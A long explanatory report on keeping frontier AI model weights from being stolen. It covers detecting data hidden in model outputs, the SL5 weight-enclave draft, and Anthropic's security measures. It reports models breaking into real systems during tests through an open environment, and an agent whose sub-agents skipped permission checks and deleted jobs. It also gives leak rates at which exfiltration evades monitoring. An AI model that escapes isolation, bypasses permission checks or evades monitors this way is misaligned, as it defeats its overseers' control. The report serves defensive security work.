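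The team tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was less than 0.09 bits per token, under 0.5 percent of the 17-bit maximum. From this, they claim that the check slows a thief by a factor of more than 200. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the results only slightly worse.

If the 1 TB model runs on a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, 0.5 percent of that output is 5 GB a day. Stealing the full file would take at least 200 days instead of one. A 200 GB copy, compressed with methods like those Brown and colleagues tested, would take 40 days instead of five hours.

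The factor of 200 somewhat overstates the check's benefit, because a thief who used all 17 bits would send gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. Compression tests by Rinberg and colleagues suggest that ordinary chatbot answers contain at most about 1.7 bits of information per token. A thief whose text had to look normal could therefore take about 100 GB a day, or the full file in ten days. The check slows that thief by a factor of about 20. The minimum is 200 days under either comparison, but the benefits of compressing answers and checking them do not multiply, so a thief facing both would still need about 200 days, not 2,000.

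The minimum time also depends on traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculated a worst case for 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. They rounded the leftover freedom up to 0.1 bits per token and found that a thief who controlled every answer could steal 1 TB in under three days. The table compares this with the estimate of 9 TB a day for Google's model APIs:

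| Service | Text sent per day | Most a thief could hide per day | Minimum time for 1 TB | Minimum time for a 200 GB compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One popular model | 1 TB | 5 GB | 200 days | 40 days |
| All of Google's model APIs | 9 TB | 45 GB | 22 days | 4 days |
| 200,000 GPUs at full speed | 69 TB | 430 GB | 2.3 days | 11 hours |

A determined attacker may also get data out faster than Rinberg's team measured. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that the slowdown can fall from 200-fold to about 100-fold.

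The paper proves a lower limit for cases where the person receiving the stolen data does not know the seeds, under extra conditions on how the service generates its random numbers. If 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token, and sending the full file would take more than two years. The paper cautions that real servers may not fit this simple picture.

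### False alarms

Rinberg's team reports a false-positive rate below 0.01 percent for the Qwen result, so the check labels fewer than one in 10,000 honest tokens as dangerous. They mention a rate of 0.1 percent only as an example of what a developer might tolerate with a much looser ceiling of about one bit per token. Neither figure includes honest tokens labeled merely suspicious, which could be up to another 0.5 percent.

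If every token classed as dangerous sets off an alarm, even a false positive rate of one in 10,000 tokens is too high. A server that checked 10,000 answers a day, each a thousand tokens long, could raise 1,000 false alarms daily. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule of this kind on series of 250 answers. It raised an alarm on at least 98 percent of the series that contained no hidden data. Rinberg's team had left developers to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

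Ortega-Fernandez and her coauthors propose keeping a running score *M*. It starts at 1, and the server updates it after each answer:

*M* ← *M*(1 + λ(*A* − *q*))

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a gap above a chosen size, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens on honest servers, and λ, which the server sets before it sees the answer, controls the size of the update. On honest traffic, *M* does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. With an allowance for errors in *q*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long monitoring continues. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different gap size, and raised no false alarms in the tests.

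This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software resemble those the developer used to estimate *q*. After a big change, the developer must estimate *q* again, using servers it knows are clean.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

A thief who tries to send out the model quickly is easy to detect. To send out the 1 TB model in ten days, the thief would have to hide 1.6 bits in every token, nearly 20 times the ceiling, and almost any answer the server checked would fail. Hiding the data in only a few answers would not help much. If 1 percent of answers carried stolen data, at most 10 GB could leave per day, and a random sample of 460 answers would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one that carried stolen data.

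The developer must also react quickly, because a thief willing to be noticed could send out a 200 GB copy in five hours. The system would have to cut off a suspect server automatically, or hold back answers until they pass the check.

At intermediate leak rates, individual tokens may look acceptable, but mismatches are more frequent or larger than on a server that isn't leaking data, so the developer has to combine evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated an attacker who did not know the seeds and leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, enough to steal the 1 TB model in roughly three to five months. Their method detected this attacker in every run, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

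An attacker who knew the seeds and leaked more slowly was harder to catch. With Qwen3-32B, which is not a mixture of experts, the method detected every such attack at 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts, it detected none at 0.030 bits. The two mixtures of experts in the test had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two models, which made leaks easier to hide. Four small models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause, but the result is worrying for developers whose largest models use it.

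A thief who sends data out slowly enough to stay within the normal variation may never set off an alarm. The only protection is then the time the theft takes, during which the developer could find the intruder by other means. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the 1 TB model would take about 17 months, and the compressed copy about three and a half months.

### What the developer has to trust

Rinberg's team assumes that the thief has full control of the inference servers but not of the systems that check them. The gateway must record every message correctly, and nobody may change the records later. The thief must not be able to influence the seeds or predict which answers the checking systems will check. Every outgoing message must belong to an incoming request, and data must have no other way out, such as through the timing of messages.

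These are demanding assumptions, because an intruder who has taken over the inference servers may be able to reach the gateway too. The design by Cankaya and colleagues, intended for checking compliance with international AI agreements, would help. Devices on every cable into and out of the data center would compute a short fingerprint of all traffic, so any later change to the records would be detectable. The devices would also send messages on a fixed schedule to remove most timing signals. Hidden data in the model's answers would then be by far the largest remaining leak.

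The verification server needs its own full copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. But it is much easier to isolate than a public server, because it only has to report whether each answer passed. At one byte per report, 10,000 reports a day come to less than 4 MB a year, while RAND's example cap for SL4 would allow 50 GB. The server can also run simple, slow software that few people need to change. Rinberg's team suggests having separate staff run several such servers, so a thief would have to break into all of them.

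### Computing cost

A model can process existing text three to ten times as fast as it can write new text, so checking an answer takes less computing power than writing it. Rinberg's team estimates that one GPU for checking is enough for about 200,000 GPUs that answer customers. At that ratio, a service that sends out 500 million answers a day could check roughly 7,500 to 25,000 of them. Holding one copy of a 1 TB model takes at least 13 GPUs, so checking needs at least that many, which is still far below 1 percent of a large service's computing power.

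At the same speeds, checking every answer before it leaves would need 10 to 33 percent more computing, and customers would have to wait for each check.

Developers can also make inference fully repeatable, which would lower the ceiling to zero. Thinking Machines demonstrated this in 2025, but its method made inference about 60 percent slower. Cankaya and colleagues point to newer software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that is supposed to slow inference very little. The verification server would have to use the same hardware or imitate it exactly, and it would still need to check a sample of answers.

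### What the check misses

The check covers only the text a model sends out, so someone could still steal the weights physically or from backups. It also cannot detect misuse in which the model's answers contain no hidden data, such as an intruder running the model where it is stored or a paying customer using its answers to train another model to imitate it.

Small secrets can still leak. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 32-byte key takes about 8,500 tokens, or nine answers of ordinary length. This is another reason to keep a checkpoint vault's private key offline.

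Some services also speed up answers by having a small model draft tokens that the large model accepts or rejects. The verification server has to reproduce this process. Some versions allow more than one acceptable token at each position, which would increase the maximum amount of data that could be hidden in the output.

### Anthropic's prototype

Developers have other reasons to check their models' outputs. Karvonen and colleagues found that the same method could almost always detect, from 300 tokens, when a service was secretly running a model at a lower, four-bit precision. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

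In April 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by September 30, a prototype for tracing model outputs to a specific set of weights. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety and security targets, explains that attackers might change a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. Tracing every output this way would make such changes harder to carry out. The stated purpose was thus to detect altered models rather than stolen ones, although recomputing outputs can help with both.

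On October 19, Anthropic reported that the prototype worked on production inference and could check that outputs came from a particular set of weights. During the project, the company also began signing all of its internal token traffic so that it could detect any later change to the tokens. It found one problem this way, an extremely rare and harmless glitch. Signing makes the records that a verification server relies on harder to falsify, but it would not by itself expose a thief who controlled the signing server.

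Anthropic originally called the project "provable inference" and renamed it "inference verification" because mathematical proof is only one way to do such checks, though it has worked on proofs too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to a model in advance and then prove that an answer came from it. Earlier systems took more than 13 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as ordinary inference. That is far too much for every answer, but proving one randomly chosen answer in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the computing a service uses.

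## Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft standard

An upload limit protects weights only if every machine that holds them is behind it. A weight enclave is a part of the network designed to meet that condition. It contains all the machines that need direct access to protected weights, runs only approved programs and has a narrow outgoing connection. Unlike a vault, it protects a model while the developer is training and using it. Thiergart and colleagues made enclaves the core of their draft standard for SL5 (version 0.1, March 2026).

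### Who wrote the draft and for what threat

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 and was part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

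The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt it now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a more ambitious target of three to six months. Secure buildings and new chip features take years, so version 0.1 covers only the requirements that developers must start on early. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, so that companies already using the catalogue can see what is new.

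The expected attacker is in RAND's top class, OC5. The main use case is a developer that has nearly automated its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of such a developer's models to come increasingly from internal research and less from customers. This makes the enclave much easier to design, because it never has to serve the public. It also means the developer has more to protect than weights, so the draft also covers research code, the data that goes into models and their outputs. The draft classifies a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, but leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions.

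### Two boundaries

The design has one boundary inside another. The outer boundary is the air gap around the "SL5 network", where the developer's staff do all their work on protected models. Traffic between the network's sites must pass through two successive encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. An inner boundary surrounds each weight enclave. The draft describes the enclaves as air-gapped too, although each has a narrow link to the SL5 network for code, requests and results.

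| | Weight enclave | Surrounding SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability on protected models | Writing code, running experiments, using lower-risk models |
| Programs | Only tested and signed code | Also code without full human review, in confined environments |
| Location | One building | Can include offices and data centers in several cities |
| Outgoing data | Physically capped; encrypted drives for anything larger | No connection to outside networks |

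The draft standard allows a developer to have several enclaves but forbids connecting them directly over a network. Staff would instead carry the 1 TB model between enclaves on an encrypted drive. This is a small burden for a finished model but a much larger one for training that spans several sites, because the machines in an ordinary training run exchange updates every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could use a form of reinforcement learning in which they exchange updates once a day on drives, but concede that the rule may make training across sites infeasible.

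The draft standard adds physical and staffing rules to its network rules. Computers emit faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so racks in an enclave need shielding that cuts the power of those signals by a factor of ten billion. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian, the most thoroughly vetted of five classes of staff. The developer would repeat custodians' vetting every 13 months.

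### Signed code and the chips that check it

Enclave machines run only programs on an approved list. The developer tests each program and adds a cryptographic signature before putting it on the list, and the machines check that signature before running the program. Nobody may write or change code interactively inside the enclave. These rules close the gap that worried RAND at SL3, where a researcher who can run any program next to the weights can probably find a way to copy them.

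Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chips to check signatures. Each chip sits in a host server, whose ordinary processor normally controls what the chip does and can read its memory. In the draft, the chip locks the host out. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, and encrypts the results before the host can access them. An intruder who took over the host would see only encrypted data.

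Checking each program separately is not enough, because programs that are harmless alone can leak weights when run in sequence. For example, one approved program might copy a block of weights to temporary memory to rearrange them, and another might send the contents of temporary memory out as results. A compromised host could leak the block by running the first program and then the second. The chip could prevent this by accepting programs only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. The developer could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination leaks data. This needs no help from chip makers but makes the software harder to write.

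Chips on sale do not yet meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on the host's processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to request them well before then.

### One research task from start to finish

Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know whether the 1 TB model internally distinguishes tests from real work. She writes her program in an office on the SL5 network. She cannot try it on the protected model, so she debugs it on a smaller model outside the enclave. She then submits the program with 10,000 prompts. Any prompts from outside the company have already gone through a separate staging area for screening.

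Reviewers read the program, run it on dummy weights and check exactly what it would send out. The draft leaves the details of this review to the developer. If the program passes, the developer signs it and sends it into the enclave, where the chips check the signature and run it.

The program records the model's internal activity as it reads the prompts. With made-up but realistic figures of 100 layers, 10,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number, each token produces 2 MB of recordings. At 500 tokens per prompt, the recordings total 10 TB, ten times the size of the weights. The program reduces them to one score per layer for each prompt, and only the resulting 2 MB table crosses the boundary.

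A dishonest researcher could fill the table with pieces of the weights instead. At one table a day, smuggling out a 200 GB compressed copy would take 274 years. The review also slows down honest researchers. If it takes a day, ten attempts at a working program take two weeks, compared with perhaps an afternoon on an ordinary cluster.

### Fitting research through the cap

The draft requires hardware to enforce the cap but gives no figure for it, only the requirement that stealing the weights should take unacceptably long. A developer that wanted stealing a 200 GB copy of the 1 TB model to take at least five years could let out 40 GB a year, or about 110 MB a day. That is enough for 27,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, which would meet the needs of several hundred human researchers.

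It would not satisfy an automated laboratory. If 10,000 copies of the model each write 50 tokens a second, they produce about 173 GB of text a day, nearly 1,600 times the cap. Thiergart and colleagues list several ways to reduce the flow:

- keep systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary
- remove the model's reasoning and send only its answers
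- combine many results into totals or averages
- extract only the information that somebody needs
- send out a high-level plan for an experiment, and let less capable models outside write the code and run it

Removing the reasoning might cut the text by 90 percent, to 17 GB a day. Encoding the rest with a small language model, as Rinberg and colleagues did, could cut it to about 1.7 GB, which is still 16 times the limit. If each copy instead worked for an hour and then sent out only a 500-token plan, the total would be 480 MB a day, or about 48 MB after encoding, which is within the limit. This would lower the quality of the work, because weaker models would carry out the strongest model's ideas and might misunderstand them.

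Each additional system moved into the enclave also brings software that somebody has to test and sign, and puts more programs close to the weights. A developer that kept solving its bandwidth problems this way would end up with most of its research inside the enclave, and software review would become the bottleneck.

Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls where the weights are not much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They treat the cap on outgoing data as the last line of defense and add monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic. The underlying NIST control requires regular tests in which the developer tries to get data out.

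### An enclave in a connected network

Researchers would notice the air gap around the research network more than any other part of the design, because it takes away their internet access and moves them into specially built rooms. A developer might therefore build only the enclaves and leave its research network online. The enclaves would still stop the simplest kinds of theft. An attacker who controlled every laptop in the company could not open the weight files from any of them, run an unsigned program next to the weights, or send data out faster than the cap allowed.

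In the full design, a thief who hid 110 MB of weights a day in research results would still have to get them off an air-gapped network. Putting the research network online removes this second barrier, so the stolen data can reach the internet as soon as it leaves the enclave. The five-year minimum then depends entirely on the cap on outgoing data and on the people who can change it.

Code is the most dangerous way into an enclave. An attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can submit a program in that person's name, or add a few lines to one that is about to go to review. Attackers can also hide malicious code in software libraries downloaded from the internet. Signing programs doesn't solve the problem, because a signature only shows who approved a program. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers tampered with the system that assembled updates for SolarWinds, a maker of network management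 software. The company signed the altered updates, and about 18,000 customers installed them. To steal the weights, malicious code inside an enclave would still have to send them out through the cap on outgoing data, but it could damage a training run without sending anything out. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the incentive for sabotage rises steeply once rival countries are close to automating AI research, since a developer that lost weeks at that point might never catch up.

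Harmful data can get into either version, because training text and test tasks have to be brought in and screening is unreliable. The air gap makes such attacks harder to refine, because an attacker outside it usually can't see how the model responds to a planted file. An attacker with a foothold in a connected research network can watch the response and use it to improve the next file.

Administrators are a more direct route to the weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides an AI data center into four zones: computing, storage, outside access, and management, from which administrators control the other three. An enclave has to include the computing and storage zones. If the management zone stays on the research network, an attacker on that network may be able to install unreviewed software on the enclave's machines. Management systems include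 a small controller in each server that lets administrators control the machine remotely. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), an intrusion into these systems can spread across a whole cluster. The foundation recommends isolating the management networks and giving them the highest level of protection.

A stolen credential lets an attacker do whatever its owner could do. A researcher's login might only let the attacker query the model and submit new code, but an approver's could get malicious code signed. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, the attackers deployed their program with a credential from a wallet engineer's computer. An enclave would be just as exposed if a credential on one laptop were enough to get code signed. Requiring two approvals doesn't help if a single tampered system can mislead both approvers, as one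 could at Bybit.

A connected research network also exposes the developer's research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of unpublished methods could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. The enclave would not prevent such a theft, because most of the knowledge of those methods is outside it.

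So the enclave alone keeps most of its value against theft of weights but loses much of it against sabotage and theft of methods. Even to protect the weights, the developer also has to take some other machines off the research network: those that build and sign code, those that approvers use to read what they are approving, the administrators' consoles, and whatever sets the cap on outgoing data. These might be a few dozen computers, and most researchers would never use them.

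### Payment cards and classified networks

Companies that handle payment cards have had to define a similar boundary for about twenty years. Their industry's security standard covers systems that store or process card numbers, and any system that connects to them or could affect their security. If nothing separates the card systems from the rest of a company's network, the standard covers the whole network. Companies therefore separate the card systems to save money. Those that do must have testers try to breach the separation at least once a year.

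In practice, the protected area tends to grow. The server that checks employees' passwords, the one that distributes software updates and the administrators' laptops can all affect the card systems, so they fall under the standard as well. A developer that drew a weight enclave's boundary only around its AI chips would likewise miss the machines that control those chips.

The best-known failure is the theft of 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013. The thieves started with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and moved from a supplier system to the checkout terminals. Assessors had certified Target as compliant that September, two months before the attack. A US Senate commerce committee staff report concluded in 2014 that the company had apparently failed to isolate its most sensitive systems properly.

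Verizon, which assesses companies against the card standard, found that 27.9 percent of the organizations it examined were fully compliant in 2019, down from 55.4 percent in 2016. These figures are only a rough indication of how well companies maintain their network boundaries, because they cover every requirement and a company can fail one while its boundary remains secure. But they suggest that an enclave that passes inspection when it opens may not pass a year later, particularly if researchers keep asking for exceptions.

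Governments use stricter boundaries between classified and ordinary networks, with devices called cross-domain guards that pass on only messages that meet rules about format and content. NIST notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack the more advanced versions of these functions. Guards work best when messages have a fixed form, such as a set of coordinates or a table of scores from an enclave. A model's written answer has no fixed form, and a guard would be unlikely to recognize weights hidden in its wording, so the cap is still necessary.

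Some of the worst breaches of classified networks bypassed the guards. In 2008, malware spread through American military networks, including classified ones, after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Two years later, the army analyst Chelsea Manning leaked hundreds of thousands of documents that she had copied from a classified network, partly onto discs. The draft's rule for large transfers creates the same risk, because a drive that legitimately carries 1 TB between enclaves carries the whole model. Encryption protects the model in transit if the key travels separately and only the destination enclave can use that key.

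AI clusters also differ from both precedents. Card companies can put filters between their internal systems, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that AI chips exchange so much data during training that inspecting it may be infeasible. It also found that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind. In practice, a developer has to treat the whole cluster as one compartment and concentrate its checks at the edge. An intruder who gets past the edge will face few obstacles besides the chips' own protections.

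More data may also cross the enclave's edge than first appears. Guo and Tomlinson note that the access zone of an AI data center handles far more work than that of a scientific supercomputer. Storage systems often bring in outside data during training and inference, and AI agents may exchange data with external systems. Each of these connections would need to move out of the enclave or go through its review.

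### Open questions and alternatives

Thiergart and colleagues single out three uncertainties that could change the design: whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, and whether long-distance network links can withstand attacks by the most capable states. Enclaves might be able to exchange data over a network if the links can withstand such attacks, but if they can't, that could rule out training across several sites.

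An appendix adds more practical questions, including how high to set the cap and whether an enclave needs its own building or just its own room or rack. It is also unclear whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether they can run all the work inside the enclave, including interpretability. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and the authors ask how much that certificate is worth compared with a government's. Target's experience suggests that even an outside certificate can give false assurance.

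Two designs from researchers at RAND avoid some of these problems by giving up flexibility. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe a design exercise for an AI data center that could resist a state attacker. They chose fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on what may enter the building, and accepted that the service would be slow and sometimes unavailable. They saw limited potential in adding controls to a general-purpose system instead. A weight enclave is closer to that alternative because researchers keep sending it new programs.

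RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference also keeps the software fixed. Its parts communicate through one-way links and mathematically verified protocols. This boundary is stronger than the enclave's, but it is practical only because the facility runs finished models. A developer that used this design for everything would have nowhere to train its next model, so the two designs would work better together, with enclaves for research and fixed facilities for finished models.

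*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company should not adopt it unilaterally, partly because less careful competitors would pressure the company to hurry. This objection is strongest against the full air gap, which slows down everyone's work, whereas an enclave in a connected network mainly slows down the people who need the weights themselves.

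Estimates of how much either version slows research are still largely guesswork. The task force is building prototype SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page recruiting research fellows for the project. The planned work includes a new version of the standard and measurements of how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Those measurements would help a developer choose between the full design and the enclave alone more than another list of controls would.

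## What Anthropic and OpenAI have put in place

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and in 2026 it tested a small isolated research environment. OpenAI reportedly keeps some of its technology on offline computers and blocks unapproved outgoing connections. Most public information about Anthropic's measures comes from the company itself, and most about OpenAI's comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times* in 2025. Neither company appears to have published the data rate that any limit allows or a measurement of how much isolation slows its researchers.

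### Anthropic's limit on outgoing data

Anthropic announced its "egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, which are separate from RAND's security levels. Opus 4 was the first model it released with the protections of the third level, ASL-3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule it out.

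Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include more than 100 controls. Many follow what other security-conscious companies already do, but Anthropic considered the limit on outgoing data more specific to AI because it relies on the weights being large. The limit restricts traffic out of the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusually heavy.

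Anthropic called these controls "preliminary", and its full report on the new measures, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), also described them as experimental. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had broken into many of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. The limits were therefore not yet that low in May 2025, and they were probably better at detecting attempts to copy the weights than at stopping them. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it thought weights might eventually need.

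To set its limit on outgoing data, Anthropic's engineers had to find out what was leaving the company's internal systems and why. Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other developers could expect the same benefit, even if their limits were too loose to delay a thief much.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists its limit on outgoing data first among ten notable controls. Anthropic describes its weights there as "multi-terabyte" and says the limit is meant to make large-scale copying slower and easier to detect, but gives no rate. That description would fit a limit of 1 TB a day, which would delay a thief copying the 1 TB model by one day, or a limit of 1 GB a day, which would delay the thief by almost three years.

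Some of the other nine controls close routes that a bandwidth limit may leave open. For example, technical rules prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Without them, a thief might copy the weights to another account at the same cloud company, where a limit on internet traffic might not apply. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials. This stops a thief who uses stolen credentials from elsewhere, but it may not stop one who has taken over an employee's computer, as attackers did with two engineers' computers before the October 2026 theft from Binance.

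It is unclear whether the bandwidth limit covers every copy of the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security. Its 2025 report lists nine kinds of control they need, which include access approval, audit logs and penetration tests but not bandwidth limits.

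Some of Anthropic's models already run in isolation. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, runs in Amazon's secret and top-secret government clouds, which are not connected to the internet. Its users need at least a secret clearance, and Anthropic does not monitor how they use it. These copies are hard to steal, but the best Claude Gov model was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also offered to the public from connected servers.

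### Attackers outside the scope

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state-backed hackers who use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so the employees best placed to steal the weights are outside the scope.

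To get access to weights, these employees still have to log in with a physical security key, explain why they need it and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. These controls make theft harder for one dishonest employee, but are less effective against two who work together.

Anthropic has given two different reasons for excluding state attackers. Its 2025 policy implied that stopping them was unnecessary, because further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In February 2026, it said instead that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

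Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept the same scope, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers and gave reasons to expect the problem to grow. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defenses. Anthropic is also making its models harder to misuse or imitate through ordinary accounts, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

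*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post, objected that this level of protection was no longer enough. The August report had revealed an internal model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released, and thezvi thought its theft would be extremely bad. Anthropic does not dispute that a state might succeed in stealing it. But because only Anthropic's staff use Model 2, the company could set a much lower limit on outgoing data for it than for a public model. It has not said whether it has done so.

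In an online discussion of Anthropic's policy, one critic argued that hundreds of people at the cloud companies, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to obtain the weights. An Anthropic employee replied that, to their knowledge, the company was highly protected against partner staff who could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights. The employee did not know in detail how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They added that people who are allowed to use sensitive data may still be unable to take it away. A limit on outgoing data helps prevent them from doing so, provided they cannot change the limit.

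Anthropic's limit on outgoing data also slows attackers that ASL-3 does not cover, since it applies to anyone who sends weights over the network. A state attacker is more likely to be able to switch it off, which is why RAND would enforce such limits in hardware at SL4. Anthropic describes its restrictions as "network-level" and has not said whether hardware enforces them.

### Outgoing connections blocked by default

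In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve security. It thought a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that its existing controls could not handle. In a risk update that month, Anthropic reported errors in its security processes, which it considered minor for Mythos Preview but unacceptable for much more capable models.

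Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The default block restricts where data can go, which complements the bandwidth limit on how much can leave. A thief has to send the weights to a destination that Anthropic has already approved, or get a new one approved.

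The strength of a default block depends on its exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, but it has not published how many remain.

Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but an outside company's test environment had been left open by mistake. Anthropic discovered this only when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to check. It had relied mainly on the environment being set up correctly, and said its internal security had played no part. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is closed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. RAND requires similar tests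 at SL4.

Monitoring inside Anthropic has gaps too. ai.rud.is describes an incident from the August risk report in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions, and without records they could not confirm what the agent had been trying to do. A bandwidth limit is useful in such cases because it works even without monitoring.

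Outsiders have checked parts of Anthropic's security. The company holds several standard certifications that require audits, and it hires penetration testers. Outside reviewers of its early ASL-3 design suggested important improvements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. But no outsider appears to have published a test of the bandwidth limit. In the August risk report, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

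### Anthropic's trial of an isolated research environment

On February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of starting one to three ambitious security projects by April 1. One candidate was a "Mock Secure Research Environment", a very small simulation of the company's main work under extreme security. It would have isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted to find out how much these measures would reduce productivity.

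Another candidate was a pilot in which all staff, including those who trained models, would use the models only through interfaces and never handle the raw weights. This resembles RAND's restricted interface for most researchers at SL3. Researchers could keep their internet connections, so the pilot would disrupt ordinary work less than an air gap. It would most affect people who study a model's internal calculations or invent new training methods. Anthropic did not choose this pilot and has not said why.

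By April 2, Anthropic had started two projects, the mock environment and the prototype for verifying model outputs. The first phase of the mock environment, due by May 15, was to produce a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

On May 5, Anthropic postponed that deadline to September 30 to free staff for broader security improvements. It also said initial discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It did not say whether the main obstacle was construction time, unsuitable hardware or lost productivity. The trial had not yet produced results, and Anthropic hoped the first phase would give it a better-grounded view.

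Anthropic's doubts are compatible with the SL5 Task Force's schedule, which aims for developers to be able to adopt its standard by 2028 or 2029. The disagreement is about whether that will be soon enough. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, and the company's broader security improvements are not due until July 1, 2027.

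On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the main parts of the goal. It had built prototype environments and run some of its workloads in them to test how much productivity would fall. It had looked at the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped work, listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them in its real systems. But it had not focused on matching physical security, because it gave priority to other work.

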